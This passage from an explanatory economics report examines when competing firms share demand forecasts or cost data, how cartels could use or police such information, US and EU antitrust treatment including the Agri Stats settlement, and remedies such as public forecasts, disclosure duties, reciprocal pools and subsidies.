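Clarke's inference fails when competing firms also gain by sharing, as they do if the news concerns their own costs, their marginal costs rise steeply, or their products differ enough. If the inspector finds that the fertiliser companies exchanged reports on the efficiency of their own plants, that is weak evidence of collusion, because competing companies would have exchanged them too.

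Even where sharing forecasts lowers firms' profits, a better-prepared supplier could make up for the loss. The economists who concluded that American carmakers were colluding relied on when the companies published their forecasts, not on the fact that they published them.

Clarke also thought that firms with much better forecasts might refuse to join a cartel that split its profits equally. But Clarke set normal demand to zero to simplify the formulas, which leaves out most of what a cartel earns. Suppose normal demand is 1 in the earlier example of one company with a careful survey and one with a cheap survey. The careful company then expects to earn 0.118 by competing with private surveys and 0.129 by taking half of the cartel's profit, so it would join.

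### What a cartel needs to know

In the standard model, a cartel does not need to pool forecasts, although Clarke treated a common forecast as a necessary step towards collusion and the lack of pooling as fairly good evidence that firms find it hard to cooperate. The two fertiliser companies have the same costs, so their joint profit depends only on total output, and the best total is half of expected demand given both surveys. They can produce exactly that total without seeing each other's surveys if each makes a quarter plus one sixth of the difference between its own reading and 1. Fixed quotas of a quarter each would be simpler and would earn 97 per cent as much.

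The cartel lacks a way to check that its members are keeping to the agreement. Suppose both companies have quotas of 0.25 and A secretly makes 0.375, its best reply to B's quota in a normal year. The extra output lowers the price by 0.125, and B has to work out whether A cheated or demand was weak. Even when A keeps to its quota, B's price forecast is typically off by 0.141 with its own survey alone and by 0.115 with both surveys, so B can't tell much from a single low price. But if somebody publishes A's output, B sees at once that A exceeded its quota.

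Demand forecasts help competing firms match output to demand but are of limited use in policing a cartel. A cartel can use firm-by-firm figures for past output to detect cheating, but those figures arrive too late to improve the decisions they describe.

### Averages, plans and public data

If firms' surveys are equally accurate, sharing only the average lets them forecast demand as well as sharing every survey would. The average is also enough for sharing private costs in the standard model with any number of firms, because a firm's equilibrium output depends only on its own cost and the total of everyone's. With three or more firms, each learns only its rivals' combined figure from the average, but with two, each can work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

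Average or total output figures can still help a cartel. Anyone who knows total output and the price can work out how strong demand was, and so whether somebody overproduced. They can't tell who did, but that doesn't matter if the cartel punishes cheating with a general price war.

The age of the data matters because a firm that cheats on a collusive arrangement keeps its gains until the others find out. Older figures delay discovery and so make cheating more profitable. Sharing plans for future output poses a different danger, since firms can announce a figure, see how rivals respond and revise it before anyone has produced anything. This fits the laboratory evidence on non-binding statements described earlier.

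Public data reach buyers and competition authorities as well as rivals, so an authority can use them to judge whether output is suspiciously low. Kakhbod and colleagues suggest that governments could look for collusion among wind producers by comparing wind forecasts with actual output. Competing producers also waste some wind, so a gap between the two doesn't prove collusion. But in the paper's model, when both producers have strong wind and know it, they sell a total of 0.667 if they compete and 0.5 if they collude.

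### Colluding over wind

*Selling Wind* also shows how two producers could collude when neither can see the other's wind. They agree to sell a total of ½, the monopoly output, whenever at least one of them has strong wind. If both do, they split the monopoly profit of ¼ equally. If only one does, it pays the other a fixed transfer out of that profit. If neither does, each sells the little it has.

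The transfer must be large enough to keep a low-wind producer in the agreement, but small enough that a high-wind producer neither leaves nor falsely reports low wind. In the earlier example, winds are independent, each producer has an even chance of high availability, and low availability is 0.1. A low-wind producer facing a high-wind rival would earn 0.052 without the agreement, so the transfer must be at least 0.052. A high-wind producer would expect to earn 0.144 without the agreement and 0.1875 minus half the transfer within it, so the transfer can be at most 0.086. It would falsely report low wind only if the transfer were above 0.1475. Any transfer from 0.052 to 0.086 therefore works.

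Kakhbod and colleagues prove that if the producers expect no penalty for colluding, a workable transfer exists for every case their model allows. Collusion raises joint profit whenever at least one producer is windy, so there is enough to compensate a partner that is not. In the example, an expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of detection) of about 0.0086 per producer would prevent collusion. That is 8 per cent of what each earns by competing. The penalty needed does not consistently rise or fall as the two winds become less alike.

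The proof assumes that the producers can enforce their agreement because everyone can verify how much each one sold. The result shows that private information about wind doesn't prevent collusion, but it doesn't show that collusion would last, because a real cartel can't take a cheating member to court.

Shared wind data would not be good evidence of a cartel, because producers gain from disclosure even without colluding. In this example, collusion raises their joint profit by 0.0171, and disclosure alone raises it by about half as much. Buyers lose only from collusion, which cuts consumer surplus from 0.135 to 0.099.

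### The law in the United States

Information sharing between competitors can be evidence of a secret agreement on prices, and Clarke proposed using it that way, but it does not prove one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output as illegal in themselves, but they usually judge exchanges of information by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The Supreme Court took this approach to price data in the 1978 *Gypsum* case, noting that such exchanges can make markets more competitive.

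For many years firms could also rely on a safe harbour. In policy statements on health care from the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told hospitals and doctors that they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or costs if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined at least five contributors, none with more than a quarter of the weight. Firms in other industries adopted the same conditions. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them outdated and too permissive about information sharing, and the FTC followed in July.

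In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. According to Mondaq's *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance*, they said the guidelines no longer reflected court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis. In February 2026, under new leadership, the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance, including on information and data sharing. They had announced no timetable by June, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ and FTC Consider New Framework for Competitor Partnerships* (2026), and were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They do not appear to have issued a replacement by early December, so firms have to rely on court decisions and settlements.

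### Agri Stats and the turkey producers

The most important recent settlement concerns Agri Stats, which collects data from American meat processors and sells them reports comparing their operations. The Justice Department sued the company in 2023, and six states joined. The complaint, published in the Federal Register as *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), alleges that chicken, pork and turkey processors sent Agri Stats detailed figures on prices, costs and output directly from their accounts, and that Agri Stats checked the figures, which made it harder for a processor to mislead its rivals. Only processors that contributed data could read the reports, and Agri Stats refused to sell them to meat buyers.

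The government's evidence on output resembles the monitoring problem above. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms, a chicken producer, told investors that there was no reason to expand, because Agri Stats data showed that "nobody's going to ramp up". In a quantity-setting market, a competing firm that learns its rivals will not expand should normally produce more. Holding back fits collusion better than competition, although a forecast of weak demand could also explain it.

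Other evidence is more ambiguous. Tyson made its participation in the pork reports depend on its rivals' participation, but competing firms would also do this if access were reciprocal. According to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026), Agri Stats replied that its reports helped producers expand output and cut costs. That is plausible for the cost data, since a processor can learn where its plants are inefficient, a benefit the standard models leave out.

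The two sides announced a proposed settlement in May 2026, after the court refused to dismiss the case without a trial. Agri Stats would stop distributing sales reports and most figures for individual companies or plants. In reports covering at least half of US sales, each average would have to combine data from at least three processors, none supplying more than 70 per cent. The figures would have to be at least 45 days old on average, and decisions about future production at least 90 days old. Agri Stats could still require processors to contribute data, but it would have to sell the reports to anyone in the country. The settlement needs a judge's approval, which still appeared to be pending in early December. Economic Liberties, a campaign group, condemned the Justice Department for dropping the case.

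The conditions are looser than those of the old safe harbour, which required five contributors, with none supplying more than a quarter of the data. If a processor supplies 20 per cent of the data behind an average and a rival supplies 70 per cent, the processor can subtract its own figures and find that seven eighths of the remaining data belongs to that rival. The 90-day rule also has limits, because chicks placed for breeding take about six months to start laying, and their offspring need more than two months to hatch and grow. A three-month-old report on breeding chicks can therefore still reveal something about supply five months ahead.

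In a separate case in Illinois, turkey buyers allege a conspiracy to cut supply and also argue that the exchange of information through Agri Stats was itself unlawful under the rule of reason. The Justice Department filed a statement in the case in March without taking a position on the merits (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). In October the judge allowed some claims against Tyson and another company to go to trial but ruled for other defendants (Law360, *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*). In November the court gave final approval to about $90 million in settlements involving six turkey producers (PYMNTS, *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements*, 2026).

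### The law in the European Union

European Union law bans firms from restricting competition through agreements or through looser coordination, called "concerted practices". The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat some exchanges of information as restrictions "by object", which means that the authority doesn't have to prove any effect on the market. The Commission's examples include exchanges about firms' future prices, production capacity and expected demand. Other exchanges are illegal only if they are likely to harm competition. To judge this, the Commission considers how detailed, old and public the data are, as well as the structure of the market.

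The guidelines set no general age at which data become safe to share, and they don't exempt firms based on market share. Data count as genuinely public only if competitors and customers can all obtain them equally easily. Even a public announcement can break the law if it works as a signal to rivals. One company's disclosure to another can also be enough, and the authorities presume that the recipient used the information unless it objects to the disclosure or reports it.

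### Where the tests and the theory differ

American and European authorities worry most about recent data on individual firms and about future plans, which fits the theory of how cartels agree and detect cheating. Neither approach depends on whether firms share information about the whole market or about themselves. Yet when firms compete on quantity, sharing information about the whole market helps buyers, while sharing information about themselves can hurt buyers. The old American safe harbour applied the same conditions to cost and price surveys, and the European guidelines treat exchanges of expected demand as especially suspect.

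Rules that require firms to wait before sharing data also remove the benefit of sharing forecasts. The fertiliser companies need each other's surveys in winter, before they choose their output, and if they had to wait three months, the surveys would arrive in spring. Averaging is a better safeguard for this kind of information because it hides individual firms' figures without making the forecast less accurate.

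Buyers' access to the data is central to the Agri Stats settlement. The Justice Department considers it a "red flag" when companies share data with their closest competitors but not the wider market. Buyers' access changes nothing in the standard models, but those models leave out bargaining. Supermarkets and restaurants negotiate with meat processors, and a buyer who knows a processor's margins can bargain harder. So we can't use the models to tell whether the government's remedy would work.

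When firms compete on price, as in the earlier example, sharing forecasts can harm buyers even without collusion. This matters for the cases against RealPage, whose software uses landlords' data to recommend rents. The Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and a court let a group of states pursue RealPage and three landlords, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). A court that looked only for an agreement on rents would miss any such harm, but the rule of reason lets it judge the exchange itself.

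## How can useful forecasts be made public when firms would not volunteer them?

The fertiliser companies conceal their surveys because disclosure helps their rivals, and competition law makes it risky to swap them privately. A government that wants firms to use better forecasts can produce its own, order firms to publish theirs, or offer firms something in return for sharing, such as a payment or access to everyone else's forecasts.

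### Forecasts from a public body

The ministry could commission its own survey and publish it. Suppose it is as accurate as each company's survey, with a reliability of ½. The table gives the surpluses from information for two companies with u = 1.

| What everyone can read | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0800 | 0.1200 | 0.2800 |
| The companies' surveys | 0.0741 | 0.1481 | 0.2963 |
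| The ministry's survey | 0.0862 | 0.1519 | 0.3243 |
| All three surveys | 0.0833 | 0.1667 | 0.3333 |

The ministry's survey raises welfare by 0.0443, nearly three times as much as publishing the companies' surveys, because it adds new information. Both companies gain from it, so neither has reason to object. Once it is public, forcing the companies to publish theirs as well raises welfare by only another 0.0091.

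If the fertiliser market has sales of £100 million a year and demand typically differs from its normal level by 0.2, the ministry's survey is worth about £770,000 a year, and publishing the companies' surveys instead is worth about £285,000. Each scheme is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. But public forecasts can lower profits when there are three or more well-informed firms, and they lead firms to do less research of their own.

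Weather forecasts suit public provision especially well. One forecast can serve every user at almost no extra cost, and publishing it doesn't reveal anything a competitor wanted to hide. A private forecaster that charged for access would turn away users it could serve for almost nothing.

Jeon, Hartman and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the economic impacts of improved wind speed forecasts*, estimated the value of better public forecasts to American electricity companies. NOAA, the US government's weather agency, runs a model that forecasts conditions for every three-kilometre square of the country. The agency tests each new version for about a year while the old one still supplies the public forecast. Jeon and colleagues compared the old and new versions' 12-hour-ahead wind forecasts with the wind that weather stations measured near 8,435 turbines, which make up 13 per cent of American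 land-based wind capacity.

Errors in either direction cost money. A utility that expects too much wind must buy replacement power at short notice, for roughly $25 to $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh), when wind power would have cost it $2. A utility that expects too little has already scheduled gas plants, which cost $26 per MWh more to run than wind. In 2015–16 the new version of the forecast cut the total error from 58 per cent of the turbines' output to 23 per cent. In 2017–18 its successor cut the error from 34 to 22 per cent. Utilities would have saved about $128 million over the two periods by using the newer versions.

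Jeon and colleagues estimated that lower electricity prices would have raised households' real income by $60 million, or by about $384 million if the other turbines had benefited equally. These household figures are less reliable than the savings estimates because the estimated household gain for each dollar that utilities save is 35 cents in the earlier period but 81 cents in the later one.

The savings are also uncertain. The weather stations measured wind at 10 metres, whereas turbine hubs stand 80 to 100 metres high, and the calculation assumes that utilities use no other forecast. The estimates exclude the cost of improving the model. They also assume that utilities pass on all their savings, so they do not measure how firms with market power would respond. The gain comes from scheduling power stations better, a benefit that the Cournot models leave out.

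Better forecasts can also be worth a lot to a single producer. Alessandrini, Davò and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of the economic impact of different wind power forecast systems*, studied an Italian wind farm that sold its power a day ahead and paid penalties when its output differed from the promised amount. Forecasts that gave the probability of each level of output raised its annual income by 23 per cent, assuming the owner knew future electricity prices, but the gain was smaller when prices were uncertain.

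A weather service cannot know everything that producers know. It can predict wind speeds at a wind farm, but not that half the turbines will be out for repair.

### A duty to publish

European electricity law requires producers to reveal some of this private knowledge. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 543/2013* (2013) requires grid operators to publish data on a central website that anyone can use for free, and requires power stations to give the operators the data they need. The Commission justified the rules partly by pointing out that large established producers had exclusive information about their own plants, which put newcomers at a disadvantage.

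| Information | Deadline for publication |
|---|---|
| Forecast of total demand for the next day, by market area | Two hours before the day-ahead market closes |
| Forecast of wind and solar output for the next day, by market area | 6 p.m. the day before delivery, with an update by 8 a.m. on the day |
| Planned or unplanned loss of 100 megawatts (MW) or more at a generating unit | One hour after the decision or the event |
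| Actual output of each unit of 100 MW or more | Five days after the event |

The rules let operators publish the wind forecast as late as six hours after Europe's main day-ahead auction closes at noon, so it can come too late to affect that auction. The law requires only the demand forecast to be published in time. Operators can publish the wind forecast earlier, and a late one still helps firms that trade on the day itself.

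The operators make the demand and wind forecasts, so this part of the law is another form of public forecasting. But producers must disclose outages at their own plants. A notice has to name the unit and give the reason and the expected return date, all of which a regulator can check afterwards.

A separate law, REMIT, bans insider trading in wholesale energy markets and adds a broader duty to disclose. According to *What is the obligation to disclose inside information?* (2025) by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, companies must promptly publish inside information about facilities they own or control, including planned and unplanned outages. They must publish it on websites that ACER has authorised. *Transparency platforms* explains that an outage of any size can count as inside information if it is likely to have a significant effect on prices. In June 2022 the Dutch regulator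 fined the energy company PZEM €150,000 for failing to publish such information, according to *Obligation to publish inside information*.

ACER describes the duty as covering a company's own business and facilities. An equivalent law for fertiliser would cover a breakdown at a plant but probably not a survey of farmers. A duty to publish surveys would also be harder to enforce, because a company could understate demand or avoid the duty by not commissioning a survey.

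Producers bear much of the cost. *Disclosure obligations in accordance with the EU Transparency Regulation*, a German guide for companies, notes that some data must be published every 15 minutes, so companies need automated reporting systems. In *The ENTSO-E Transparency Platform*, Hirth and colleagues (2018) reviewed the central website and found mixed data quality and a range of shortcomings. They suggested giving users more say in how the site is run.

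Lazarczyk and Le Coq, in *The Competitive Effect of EU Transparency Reforms*, studied how the reforms affected prices in Nord Pool, the Nordic electricity market. The central website opened in January 2015, and in October 2015 companies had to start reporting their trades to regulators under REMIT. Lazarczyk and Le Coq expected the website to weaken competition because it helps producers estimate their rivals' costs. In their preliminary results, however, average prices fell after the website opened and again after October. Prices also began to react more strongly to recent shocks.

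This is weak evidence that publication lowered prices. The study compares periods before and after the reforms but doesn't include a similar unreformed market. Nordic prices also depend heavily on rainfall, because much of the region's electricity comes from hydropower. The reforms may have added little, as Lazarczyk and Le Coq note that Nord Pool has had a system for announcing capacity changes since about 2005.

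### Reciprocal access

Under reciprocal access, only firms that contribute information see the pooled results, so a firm that stays out knows less than the firms that share. In Kirby's survey of 64 American trade associations, 24 exchanged information among members, and eight of those had this rule.

Two firms would still not share, as shown earlier, because the pool ends when one leaves. With more than two firms, the rest can keep sharing without the one that leaves.

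Suppose five firms each have a survey with reliability ½, and let u be 1. The table gives each firm's profit from information, in thousandths, for different pool sizes.

| Firms in the pool | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.25 |
| 2 | 30.61 | 28.34 |
| 3 | 28.10 | 25.49 |
| 4 | 25.51 | 22.96 |
| 5 | 23.15 | – |

If all five firms share, none wants to leave, because a firm that left alone would earn 22.96 instead of 23.15. Kirby's formula and the one in *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition*, by Liu and Rahimian, both give 22.96 for the outsider's profit. If everyone could read the pooled forecast, a firm that left alone would earn 30.56, so it would leave.

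Each firm would still be better off with no pool, earning 31.25. A pool of two or three also would not last, because each member would earn more by leaving. For example, a member of a pool of three earns 28.10 but would earn 28.34 outside it. But once three firms are bound to share, the other two gain by joining.

Firms that expect an association to lower their profits have good reason not to set one up. A ministry could start one by requiring or paying three of the five firms to contribute. The other two would then join voluntarily, and no single firm would gain by leaving. Buyers would gain 55 thousandths, and the firms together would lose 40.5 thousandths.

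The incentive to stay is weak, though. If demand typically differs from its normal level by 0.2, a firm that leaves a pool of five loses about 0.03 per cent of its profit, and the bother of taking part could easily outweigh that loss. With ten firms, the loss is about 0.2 per cent.

Sharing also requires reasonably good surveys. Liu and Rahimian work out when no firm wants to leave a pool that includes every firm. Their condition implies a minimum reliability of 0.68 for three firms, 0.53 for four, 0.48 for five and 0.42 for ten. At a reliability of ½, a full pool is therefore stable only with five or more firms. The minimum keeps falling as firms are added, but never below about 0.38.

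Competition authorities may suspect an association like this because it keeps its data from buyers. A public body could reduce the suspicion by running the pool itself, releasing only the average forecast, and publishing it after firms have chosen their output.

### A platform with its own forecast

Liu and Rahimian study a digital platform that collects firms' surveys, adds random errors to them to protect the firms, and combines them with its own forecast. Only firms that contribute a survey receive the result.

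Adding errors, or noise, does not persuade two firms to share if the platform has no forecast of its own. When t = ½ and u = 1, sharing without noise lowers each firm's profit by 0.0059. The loss falls to 0.0037 if the noise has the same variance as the survey's own error, and to 0.0005 at ten times that variance, but no amount of noise turns it into a gain. Noise hides A's survey from B and B's from A equally, and the platform has no other information to offer.

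The platform's own forecast changes this because a company that stays out loses access to it. If that forecast has a reliability of ¼ and the platform adds no noise, the companies earn the following profits from information, with A's listed first.

| | B stays out | B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | 0.0800, 0.0800 | 0.0740, 0.0932 |
| A joins | 0.0932, 0.0740 | 0.0778, 0.0778 |

Each company does better by joining, whatever the other does, so both join. Each then earns a little less than if the platform did not exist, while buyers gain 0.0356 and welfare rises by 0.0311. If the platform gave its forecast to everyone and left the surveys private, welfare would rise by only 0.0180. A body with a useful forecast can therefore raise welfare more by offering it in exchange for the companies' surveys than by giving it away.

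The forecast does not have to be very good for firms to join the platform. With two firms, both gain from joining once the forecast's reliability is above about 0.16, and above 0.36 they also earn more than they would without the platform. With five firms, a reliability of only 0.05 makes joining worthwhile however many others have joined, so the pool does not collapse at two or three members. Each firm would still lose about a quarter of the profit it earns from information, so the firms would probably oppose the platform even though each would join it.

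Liu and Rahimian prove that noise can persuade firms to participate when the platform's forecast is too weak to do so alone. The table shows the effect for two firms when that forecast has a reliability of 0.1. In this case, the platform needs noise with about six times the variance of each survey's error.

| Arrangement | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No platform | 0.0800 | 0.1200 | 0.2800 |
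| Sharing without noise, which the companies refuse | 0.0754 | 0.1508 | 0.3016 |
| Sharing with enough noise for the companies to join | 0.0789 | 0.1257 | 0.2836 |
| Platform gives its own forecast to both, surveys stay private | 0.0808 | 0.1249 | 0.2865 |

Noise removes most of the gain from sharing. In this example, the platform would do better to publish its own forecast and ignore the companies' surveys.

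Liu and Rahimian's finding that noise lowers every surplus comes from a formula that assumes firms act only on what the platform releases. But in their own analysis of whether firms join, firms also use their private surveys whenever there is noise. In the example, the formula would put welfare at 0.126, far below the 0.280 without a platform. The table includes firms' use of their own surveys, and welfare is then slightly higher than without the platform. Noise also raises firms' profits compared with noise-free sharing, which is why they join.

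### Paying for forecasts

Firms might sell their forecasts to each other if the buyer gained more than the seller lost. In the fertiliser duopoly the buyer gains less, because each survey released lowers the companies' joint profit. If the products differ enough, a sale can benefit both firms. At g = ½, the value used in earlier examples, sharing A's forecast lowers A's profit by 0.0188 and raises B's by 0.0229.

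Wind data are easier to sell. In the marketplace that Goncalves, Pinson and Bessa proposed, a producer has a reason to buy its neighbour's data if they help it avoid penalties, and its gain doesn't reduce the neighbour's sales. The neighbour may still want compensation if the data help a competitor. A marketplace also leaves the forecast private, since only buyers of the data benefit. A grid operator could solve this by buying the data and using them in the wind forecast that it already has to publish.

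It makes sense for the public to pay for demand surveys, because buyers gain more from publication than the firms lose. In the £100 million market, publication is worth about £490,000 a year to buyers and costs the two companies about £210,000. Farmers are unlikely to organise the payment, since each would gain whether or not they contributed, so the ministry would have to pay from taxes.

The payment needed depends on the terms of the offer. If the ministry pays each company that publishes, whatever the other does, it must pay each at least 0.0231, because a company that refuses can still read its rival's survey. The total, 0.0463, is more than the 0.0281 that buyers gain. If the ministry instead pays only when both companies publish, and publishes nothing otherwise, a refusal means that neither survey is published, so a payment of 0.0059 to each is enough.

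A subsidy can also restore research that publication discourages. In an earlier example, a survey costs 0.03, and publication leads the two companies to buy one survey in total instead of two. Suppose the ministry publishes every survey but contributes 0.0115 to the cost of each. Each company then buys its own survey. Welfare after survey costs is 0.236, compared with 0.192 under publication alone and 0.220 if surveys stay private. Compared with private surveys, each company earns 0.0056 more, and buyers gain 0.0051 even after paying for the subsidy.

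A ministry that pays for surveys needs to know that the results are reported honestly. It can commission the surveys from an independent surveyor, or hold back part of the payment until it can compare the results with actual demand. One inaccurate survey is weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest surveyors make errors too, but the ministry would eventually catch a company that understated demand year after year.

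### Which remedy suits which market?

| Remedy | Main cost | Likely opponents | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public forecast | Producing it, and less private research | Industries with three or more well-informed firms | Weather and other conditions that outsiders can measure |
| Duty to publish | Reporting systems and enforcement | Established firms with the best information | Facts that a regulator can check, such as outages |
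| Reciprocal access | Getting enough firms to start | The firms as a group, and competition authorities | Five or more firms with fairly good forecasts |
| Platform with its own forecast | Making the forecast and withholding it from firms that stay out | The firms as a group, if the forecast is weak | Small industries where the platform knows something useful |
| Payment | Public money | Taxpayers | A few firms with costly surveys |

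The fertiliser ministry can combine these remedies by commissioning its own survey, with a reliability of ½, and offering the results only to companies that hand over theirs. If both companies accept, each earns 0.0833, compared with 0.0800 if the ministry does nothing. A company that refuses while its rival accepts earns 0.0661. Both would therefore accept without being forced or paid, and the market would reach the highest welfare in the first table, 0.3333.

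The companies would prefer the ministry to publish its survey with no conditions, because each would then earn 0.0862. They might lobby for this on the grounds that taxpayers had paid for the survey. The ministry would also have to keep the pooled forecast from other producers until everyone had chosen their output, because a company that could read it without contributing would keep its own survey private.
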